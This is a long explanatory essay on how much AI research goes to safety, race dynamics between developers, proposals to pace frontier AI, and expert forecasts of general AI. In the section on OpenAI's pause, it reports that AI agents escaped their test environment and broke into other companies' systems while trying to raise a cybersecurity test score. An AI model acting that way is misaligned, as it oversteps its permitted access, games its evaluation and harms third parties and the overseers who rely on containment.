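Safety's share of conference papers has grown quickly from 0.3% in 2019, when the count also included a third conference. The largest topic over the whole period is interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, with 657 papers. Only nine papers concern methods for controlling a model that may be misaligned. Most of the growth has come from researchers outside the organisations and funders known for safety. The count is a poor guide to the balance of research inside companies. In *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is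 Safety?*, Finke sorted the publications of three leading companies by title and found that safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. But commenters pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear on a separate site. They also pointed out that companies rarely publish research that improves their best models. Published work therefore probably overstates safety's share of their research.

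Staff counts are also uncertain. The figure of 373 comes from a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which lists about 200 safety staff at OpenAI. The 2025 count listed 15 technical researchers and 10 people in governance there. OpenAI may have hired in the months between, but most of the difference probably comes from different definitions of who works on safety. The 3.4% is also a share of all employees, including those who do no research.

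There seems to be no reliable total for spending on either kind of research. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for investment in safety research to keep pace with capability, and puts this year's investment in AI above the annual output of one of the world's 30 largest economies. It is unclear how much of that investment goes to either kind.

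Computing power may be the most useful measure, because companies can log it and experiments depend on it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), research and development done by AI used about 12% of Anthropic's research computing in one week, twice as much as safety work. The two categories may overlap, and that week may not be typical.

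### How much people have proposed

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. If computing power is a fair stand-in for budgets, Anthropic would have to raise its share more than fivefold. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, asks for a quarter of computing power by the time models reach a set score on a capability index. The latest GPT model that the proposal cites scores 169. The figure of 25% comes from nuclear power stations, where safety often takes 20–30% of the construction cost, and ptd admits that it would not be enough. (Jones's optimal spending is a share of a whole economy's output, so it is not comparable with either figure.)

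Reserving a minimum share of research computing for safety does not necessarily slow capability research. Suppose a company's research computing doubles in a year while safety's share rises from 6% to a third. The share for everything else falls from 94% to 67%, but the amount of computing it gets still grows by more than 40%. A minimum also gives companies an incentive to label borderline work, such as RLHF, as safety research.

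A limit on capability research avoids the first problem and makes the second easier to handle, because work that is hard to classify can count toward the limit. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) give the example of a company that cuts capability research from 66% of its computing power to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. They think ordinary record-keeping would not stop companies from disguising their work, but stronger audits could hold the error to about 6%.

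The extra computing power for safety can come from customers instead of capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator who can move it this way. In the main case, the chance of a catastrophe is 75% at full speed, and taking computing power from customers early lowers it to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point. This challenges the idea that capability research has to slow down. However, the model limits in advance how long the regulator may delay any capability, so it does not test the long delays that some supporters of the alignment-first view want. Gan also finds that a company loses little by committing a fixed share of its computing power to safety before anyone knows how well safety research will work, unless that research also advances capability.

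## Whether researchers, companies and states would hold capability back

A company that would like everyone to slow down may still press ahead if it expects its rivals to press ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. All the developers in the model want to avoid a disaster, yet competition can lead them to accept a high chance of one. They take the least risk when no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own.

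### How competition lowers safety

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* sets how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When *µ* is large, a team gains little by taking more risk.

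Suppose two developers have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, both know this, and *e* is 1. If the leader took every precaution, its score would be 0.5. The follower would then beat it by choosing a safety level just under 0.7, because a nearly 70% chance of success is better than losing, which is worth nothing to it. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.3, which raises its score to 1.2. The follower could match that only by dropping all precautions, so the leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

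The leader's safety in this case is its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead were 0.9 instead of 0.3, the chance of disaster would be 10%. If the lead stayed at 0.3 but the enmity were 0.5, the leader could keep its safety at 0.6, because the follower would accept losing to a fairly careful rival.

Now suppose that neither developer knows its own capability or the other's, only that both lie between 0 and 2. A developer that lowers its safety from 1 by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/2. But it already had an even chance of winning, and when it would have won anyway, the cut only adds danger, for an expected loss of *ε*/2. It gains nothing overall, so both developers stay completely safe.

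The model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*µ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, because it would probably lose otherwise. When all teams know each other's capabilities, even a strong team takes risks if a rival is close behind. Shared knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge. With two teams and both *e* and *µ* at 0.5, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when each knows both.

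Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. Their result about information is harder to apply, because publishing measurements of how fast each company is advancing could make a race worse, but companies and governments need that kind of information to check that a rival is keeping an agreement. The model describes teams that have no agreement, so it is a reason to be careful about publishing such measurements during a race, but not to oppose inspections under a treaty.

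The model also assumes that the winner takes everything. A real company can earn a great deal in second place, which weakens the pressure to cut corners. The model further assumes that every team knows exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, but a company that underestimates the danger would take more risk than the model predicts. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses a similar choice, whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same decision, and argues that people lack even a clear framework for thinking about its likely outcomes.

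### What AI researchers want

Most AI researchers want more safety research, but they disagree about whether AI progress should slow down. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, about 70% thought society should prioritise AI safety research more than it did. About 35% wanted AI progress to be slower, a similar share wanted it to be faster and 27% were content with the current speed, according to The Decoder. The 15.6% who wanted much faster progress outnumbered those who wanted much slower progress by about three to one. At least some of those who wanted more safety research must therefore have been happy for capability research to continue at full speed, a position closer to joint development than to the alignment-first view.

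A University College London team surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, before the release of the first models that reason at length. Four in ten said that AI should not be developed as fast as possible, and 29% said it should. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the team's paper on the survey, reports that 3% named existential risk as their main worry. Many researchers who oppose maximum speed therefore have other reasons, and a slowdown meant only to give alignment research more time might not satisfy them.

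By November 2026 opinion seemed to have moved. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. How much change the survey shows depends on who answered and how the question was worded. Frontier development is only part of AI research, so someone could want the largest models to advance more slowly while medical AI speeds up. The result also combines people who want a somewhat slower pace with people who want no further progress.

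### A call for tools

Employees of AI companies made the most prominent request of the year. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published on 28 July, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. An early version had 1,171 signatories and a later one had 1,386. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check who nearly a quarter of them were.

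The statement says that industry, governments and society "may need the option to buy time" and that the means of doing so do not yet exist, but it does not ask anyone to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a request for tools to use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. People who disagree about whether or when a slowdown is needed could therefore all sign it.

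The signatories differ widely in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race, the problem Armstrong and colleagues modelled. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. In the later version of *Pacing the Frontier*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that the effort can only work internationally and could make things worse if done badly.

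A tool of this kind would have to show each company that the others were complying. The strong audits Dean and Larsen have in mind might do this, but companies would first have to give the auditors access.

Some of the opposition to the statement comes from different expectations about how fast AI will advance. Mowshowitz argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that opponents who want AI to go "fast" have in mind a speed that is extraordinary by historical standards but well short of what many signatories fear. If he is right, evidence about how quickly automated research will advance could change some opponents' minds.

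### A pause at OpenAI, and calls for a wider one

OpenAI slowed its AI development in July after its AI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Modal Labs and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the break-in forced the company to pause its model training. Axios later described this as a pause in parts of OpenAI's frontier development.

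The pause shows that a leading company can stop some capability research without waiting for its rivals. But OpenAI paused after its agents had already done damage, and that is much easier to justify to staff and investors than a pause based on a forecast. The evidence that the pause happened also comes from OpenAI. Altman went on to say developers may have to pace AI so that society has time to prepare for new capabilities, but he didn't commit OpenAI to another pause.

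The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already favoured a slower pace of AI development at the World Economic Forum in January, but both doubted that an international agreement was feasible, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

The calls grew louder in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Common Dreams quotes Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, as saying that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Several chief executives then called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

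A company can easily call for a joint slowdown, but it is hard to hold the company to that call. One that sincerely wants a slowdown has the same reason to race in the meantime as one that only wants to look responsible. The available outside evidence suggests that Anthropic is accelerating. In November, the independent evaluator METR found that AI development there had nearly doubled in speed.

### Objections from Washington and Beijing

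President Donald Trump opposes slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Axios quotes the US Treasury's position: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." China has called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

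These objections are stronger against a pause by one country than against an agreement between countries. In the race model, a team that takes more care by itself may lose to a less careful one, but it could still gain from an arrangement under which every team takes more care. If China refused to slow down alone, that would therefore be little evidence of whether it would slow down together with the United States. But mutual suspicion is an obstacle to such an agreement, since higher enmity makes each side less willing to let the other win, even when the other is being careful.

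Compliance with an agreement would also need to be checked. Getting companies and countries to slow down could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties, according to an expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). At a conference in November, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause in frontier training, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, *DealBook AGI panel*, 2026).

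How much surveillance a ban needs depends on what it forbids. Training a frontier model takes so many advanced chips that governments could monitor large data centres rather than everyone who owns a computer. But better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given ability, so a limit on large training runs would have to become stricter over time, or governments would have to monitor research on algorithms as well. Hodak's objection would then be much stronger.

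*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests starting with an easier step, a survey of American and Chinese experts on AI's risks and the best ways to reduce them. It predicts that the experts would give contradictory answers today, but that views will converge as the dangers become more obvious. But if Irving is right that decisive evidence will come too late, views will also converge too late.

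American voters are less worried about China than their president is. In the poll by the AP-NORC polling centre that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. People who think AI is moving too fast may not support a particular law, but a government that restrained AI companies would not obviously be acting against public opinion.

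Some security specialists also support binding rules. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 93% of the 42 experts who answered the cybersecurity questions favoured mandatory regulation of cybersecurity risks. Such rules would allow capability research to continue as long as companies took the required precautions.

### Whether staff should leave

Employees could slow a company down by refusing to work for it. In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. His advice conflicts with the argument that careful people have the most influence inside those companies. Many resignations at once could slow a company considerably, but a single one may have little effect on its speed and leaves one fewer person inside to argue for caution.

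*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a way for researchers to leave together instead of one by one. They would pledge to walk out only if a set condition were met, and an indicator would show when it was close. The proposal provisionally covers seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, so that a walkout would not simply help foreign competitors. It would begin with a survey, which could be useful even without a walkout because researchers would learn how many colleagues shared their fears.

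Nobody could force researchers to keep a promise to walk out. Those most likely to leave are also the most worried about safety, so a partial walkout could make a company less careful without slowing it much. Staff also lose bargaining power as AI takes over their work. Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its stock market listing that its model Claude writes over 90% of the company's code.

### The charge of hypocrisy against Anthropic

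That disclosure comes from *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute published just before the listing in support of a statement against the company. The signatories include several winners of the Nobel Prize and the Fields Medal, a co-founder of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and the psychologist Steven Pinker. They reject Anthropic's pursuit of technological dominance and want to curb its political influence.

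Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accuses Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, wants Anthropic to stop immediately and push for a law that would make its competitors stop too.

The race model predicts that even frightened developers will cut corners, so Anthropic's speed does not prove that its warnings are insincere. Its behaviour towards regulation is better evidence, because a company caught in a race it dislikes should welcome rules that bind everyone. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic refused to support a Californian safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions, and that a leaked draft of Anthropic's own proposed law would weaken state regulation. This is an opponent's account, and a company can have good reasons to object to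 a badly written bill. But competition from China or OpenAI did not force Anthropic into the choices described here.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward laws that could restrain every American developer at once. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals, none of which had become law by early December. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how far they would restrain companies before a model is finished:

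- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow.

Approval before release would protect the public from a dangerous product, but it would not necessarily slow capability research. A company could keep an unapproved model internal and use it to develop the next one, which is how recursive self-improvement would begin. The SAFE AI Act goes further because it addresses the growth of capability, and its evaluators could see models that the public cannot.

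It is also the least certain to arrive in time. The draft has one Republican supporter, and to become law it needs either the signature of a president who opposes slowing AI down or two thirds of the votes in both houses. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after that, which would be mid-2028 if it became law on the first day of 2027. Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR will probably have arrived by then.

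## What surveys, forecasting panels and individual experts say

Lifland and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research within about a year, but most people who have given a date for general AI expect it to take longer. In 2023 a large group of AI researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Experienced forecasters have given dates from the early 2030s to the late 2050s, while some heads of AI companies expect general AI before 2030. All of these dates are personal judgements and depend heavily on who is asked and how the question is worded.

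### How the largest survey of researchers works

The research project AI Impacts has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 the team wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals, about 20,000 people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method, the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting mainly people who worry about AI. The team also paid respondents and sent reminders. Of those contacted, 2,778 people (about 15%) took part.

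No respondent answered every question. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each person a version of the survey, and 1,714 people forecast when HLMI would arrive, while 774 forecast FAOL. They also randomly assigned how people stated their forecasts. Half named the years by which they thought the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Because the versions were assigned at random, a large difference between the answers probably comes from the questions rather than the people.

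Each respondent thus supplies three points on a curve. The team fits a gamma distribution to them, which is a standard curve for waiting times:

*F*(*t*) = 1 / (Γ(*k*)*θ*^*k*) × ∫₀^*t* *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*/*θ*) d*x*

Here *F*(*t*) is the probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years. *k* sets the curve's shape, *θ* sets its timescale, and the gamma function Γ(*k*) scales it so that it approaches 1. Because only *k* and *θ* can be adjusted, the curve usually cannot pass through all three points and only approximates them. Every gamma curve also approaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view of a respondent who thinks machines may never reach the milestone.

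Averaging these curves year by year gives a different result from averaging the respondents' dates. Suppose one respondent's curve reaches 50% after 10 years and another's after 100, and both have the simplest gamma shape (*k* = 1). After 26 years the first curve is at 83.5% and the second at 16.5%, so their average reaches 50% then, whereas the average of the two dates is 55 years.

### Fifty years of answers

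In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists on when machines would reach the intelligence of an adult human. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 that used the older and easier definition of HLMI. The median respondent gave HLMI even odds of arriving by 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

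AI Impacts has kept its questions almost unchanged, so its own rounds are easier to compare:

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | More than 60 years after HLMI |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) originally gave the HLMI date as 2059, which the team later changed by a year after cleaning the data again. With either date, the forecast barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years closer by 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2023 round also covered more conferences, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference to opinion.

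Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks included in both rounds, the forecast dates moved only one year earlier on average, and eleven moved later. The 13-year change therefore looks more like a shift in respondents' general impression of the field than the sum of new views about what AI would soon be able to do.

Some of the 2023 answers are already out of date. Respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, but one of the prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved using AI in November 2026.

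AI Impacts held its fourth survey round in December 2024 and published the results 21 months later, in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the expected arrival of advanced AI as "sooner than we thought". The respondents answered before AI agents could do long software tasks on their own, so their answers are a better guide to how opinion changed after 2023 than to what researchers think now.

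### Two wordings, seventy years apart

The survey's oddest result is the 69-year gap between its 2023 dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the two answers cannot both make sense. Different people answered the two questions, so the contradiction is in the group's combined answers, and no single respondent need have contradicted themselves.

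The gap is also wider at higher probabilities. The average forecast gives HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, a gap of only ten years. The two forecasts differ mostly in how long the last and hardest work is expected to take.

Grace and colleagues consider several explanations for why respondents forecast full automation of labor (FAOL) later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so respondents may have allowed for wars or other disasters when answering the other questions. But a straight line between the two known points on the FAOL curve gives about a 15% chance of full automation by 2047, the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance. For disruption to explain the whole difference, respondents would have to think it about 70% likely to prevent full automation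 by then.

The respondents who dated the full automation of labor (FAOL) had just dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Looking for the hardest case may have pushed their FAOL dates later. They are less likely to have been thinking mainly of manual skill, since the occupations they named were most often in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77).

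Forecasts about AI research allow a direct comparison between a task and an occupation. Respondents gave even odds that AI could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper within 19 years, by about 2042. Yet *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by 80,000 Hours, reports that the median respondent saw only a 10% chance that AI could do the whole job of an AI researcher by 2043. Researchers do more than write papers, and the two figures combine people's answers in different ways, but the difficulty of manual work such as surgery or plumbing can't explain this gap. The word "occupation" itself seems to make people expect a longer wait, perhaps because they picture a person being replaced and not just a piece of work getting done.

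Forecasts for the same milestone also depend on how the question is asked. People who named a year for each probability gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, by 2040, while those who gave a probability for each period put the 50% point at 34 years, or 2057. Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts, so the team weights them equally, and the published date of 2047 falls between the two.

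Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis for AI Impacts shows how much also depends on what analysts do with the answers. He made three main changes:

- He combined the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, since they seem to describe nearly the same event.
- For each year he took the median probability instead of the average, so a minority with very early dates counts for less.
- He replaced the gamma distribution with curves that pass through all three of a respondent's points. This made little difference.

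This is how Adamczewski arrives at a 20% chance by 2048, rather than the usual headline figure of 50% by 2047. He does not claim that the median is clearly better than the average, and there is a case for the average, because a small group that expects general AI very soon may know something others don't. But anyone who cites 2047 as what AI researchers believe has chosen the wording that gives the earlier date and a method that gives early forecasts more weight.

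### Who answers the survey

Another worry about Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, is that 85% of the people invited did not reply. A commenter on the paper argued that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

AI Impacts replies that few people could have quit the survey because of its subject. Around 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who had hardly thought about such machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence about the answers on risk but weaker evidence about dates, because a researcher can expect general AI soon without worrying about it.

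The most useful check for nonresponse bias in the forecast dates compares people by where they studied. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and people in this group were 84% as likely as the average invitee to reply. If they made up half of those invited, correcting for their lower response rate would make the forecast date about one year earlier, which is far less than the effect of question wording. Opinions that nobody can look up, such as impatience with predictions, could still bias the result by more.

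Sarma and colleagues add that the survey may overrepresent optimists about the field, because its respondents chose to work in it. A higher response rate would not fix this. Researchers also have no special training in forecasting, and someone who knows one kind of algorithm very well may have little idea how fast chips will improve or investment will grow.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The LEAP panel is smaller but much more recent. Its members are selected AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (forecasters with an excellent record on short-range questions). The Forecasting Research Institute asked them about AGI, using the panel's own definition, between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

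The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying by 0.8 turns the experts' conditional chances into overall ones:

| Year | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
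|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2057 | About 62% | About 50% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The conditional chance is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. It must reach 62.5% for the overall odds to be even, which happens around 2057 on a straight line between those dates. The popular summary that experts expect AGI by 2050 is therefore about seven years too early.

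This calculation uses the medians of two separate lists of answers, but the result depends on which answers belong to the same people. For example, three panelists might give AGI a 50%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100, and a 30%, 62.5% and 90% chance of arriving by 2057 if it does arrive before 2100. If the answers pair up from lowest to highest, the panelists' overall chances of AGI by 2057 are 15%, 50% and about 86%, and the median is 50%, as in the table. If they instead pair up as 50% with 62.5%, 80% with 90%, and 95% with 30%, the overall chances are about 31%, 72% and 29%, and the median falls to 31%. People who are more confident that AGI will come probably also expect it sooner, so the real panel may be closer to the first case.

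The panel's date may also differ from the date the technology first exists. A company might have a suitable system for some time before selling it, and the panellists might then argue for a while about whether it qualifies, so someone who expected the system in 2048 could sensibly answer 2050. A footnote to the published results also describes the milestone more strictly, as beating the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work.

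The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after commenters on its *Introducing LEAP* found that it had misread answers to an earlier question about what the panel would think. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios. An answer of 25% could mean a one-in-four chance that everyone would choose the scenario, or near certainty that a quarter of them would. The AGI question avoids this confusion because panellists give the probability that a majority will agree.

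In the same round, experts gave on average a 24% chance that by 2040 AI's impact would be comparable to that of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. The combined 35% is well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some of the difference may arise because the impact figures are averages, while the AGI figures are medians. Many panellists may also expect enormous effects from systems that don't meet this definition of AGI, for example because they do some occupations brilliantly and others badly.

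The panel's forecasts have moved slightly towards higher impact. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose by 0.20 on a ten-level scale and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Nearly three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. They answered before the wave of mathematical proofs in the second half of 2026, so their views may have moved further since.

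### Metaculus and other forecasters

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, which it combines into one prediction. Its question about general AI has drawn nearly 2,000 responses. 80,000 Hours reports that in February 2026 the forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

Metaculus counts a single system as general AI if it passes four tests:

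- It holds its own in a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to tell it from a person.
- It assembles a complicated model car from written instructions when someone connects it to suitable robotic hardware.
- It answers at least 90% of the questions correctly on a broad academic exam, with no subject below 75%.
- It solves at least 90% of a set of programming problems at the level of a job interview.

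80,000 Hours considers the definition too strict because it includes the car test, and robots lag behind other kinds of AI. LEAP's panellists could ignore that obstacle. 80,000 Hours also considers the definition too lax, since the other tests are much easier than doing a job. A system could pass all of them and still be unable to carry out a month-long project or have an original scientific idea.

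As recently as 2020, the median Metaculus forecast put general AI 50 years away. That gap has since shrunk, mostly because forecasters now expect general AI earlier. But in the year to February 2026, the dates by which they gave it a 25% and a 50% chance of arriving each moved two years later.

Other forecasters have used nearly the same definition, which makes it easier to see how forecasts depend on who makes them. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of very successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, which probably explains part of the difference. Selection may explain another part, because people who spend their free time forecasting AI tend to think already that it matters. They may also know more about it, and the forecasts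 alone don't show which effect is larger.

All of these forecasters earned their reputations by predicting events a few months or years away, usually in politics or economics. They could learn from past elections and recessions, but there is no past arrival of general AI to learn from.

### Company leaders and their staff

The people who run AI companies give the earliest dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years.

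Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, now expects general AI within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* in October 2026. That would be between late 2028 and late 2029, which is within the earlier five-year window, so much of the wait is shorter because time has passed. But Hassabis also said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." He defines general AI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity.

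His co-founder Shane Legg expects an easier milestone sooner. In November 2026 Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50% and provisionally estimated it at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg has used the term for an agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. A typical person could not have discovered general relativity, so Legg's system could exist for years before any system passed Hassabis's test.

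Company leaders have an incentive to give early dates, because a belief that general AI is close helps them raise money and hire researchers. They also work in the field because they think it will succeed. But they see models months before anyone else does, and the incentive does not explain every early date. Legg was already forecasting human-level AI for around 2028 in a 2011 blog post, when DeepMind was about a year old. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic about the 18 months to October 2026, while most other groups had expected too little progress.

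*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Anthropic, found that 91% of the company's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff and 5% of American workers expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

People who expect fast progress are more likely to apply to an AI company, so some of this gap must have existed before they were hired. But the staff also have different experience with AI. Among employees, 59% say it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. Much of Anthropic's work is programming, which AI does unusually well. A nurse or an electrician who expects less may be just as right about their own job. Separating the effects of selection and experience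 would require asking people for their forecasts before they joined and again a year or two later.

### Comparing the dates

Many of these forecasts do not contradict each other, because they are about different events:

| Who | When they answered | What has to arrive | 25% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Late 2023 | HLMI: every task, physical work included | Early 2030s | 2047 |
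| AI researchers | Late 2023 | FAOL: every occupation, physical work included | Not given here | 2116 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Agreement that AI outperforms strong professionals at non-physical work | About 2042 | About 2057 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | Four tests, one of them with a robot | 2029 | 2033 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Nearly the same tests as Metaculus | About 2048 | Not given here |
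| Shane Legg | November 2026 | Typical human cognitive abilities | Not given here | Before 2028 |

The LEAP date for 25% comes from the same rough calculation as the one for 50%.

Legg's forecast and the LEAP experts' forecast are about thirty years apart, but Legg's is for a system that can match ordinary people, while the panel's is for one that can beat nine out of ten professionals in every office occupation. Legg and the panel could agree about the next five years of research and still give very different dates. Metaculus and LEAP also use different definitions. A system that passed the exam, programming test and conversation test in the Metaculus definition, and could build a model car, would still be far from meeting LEAP's.

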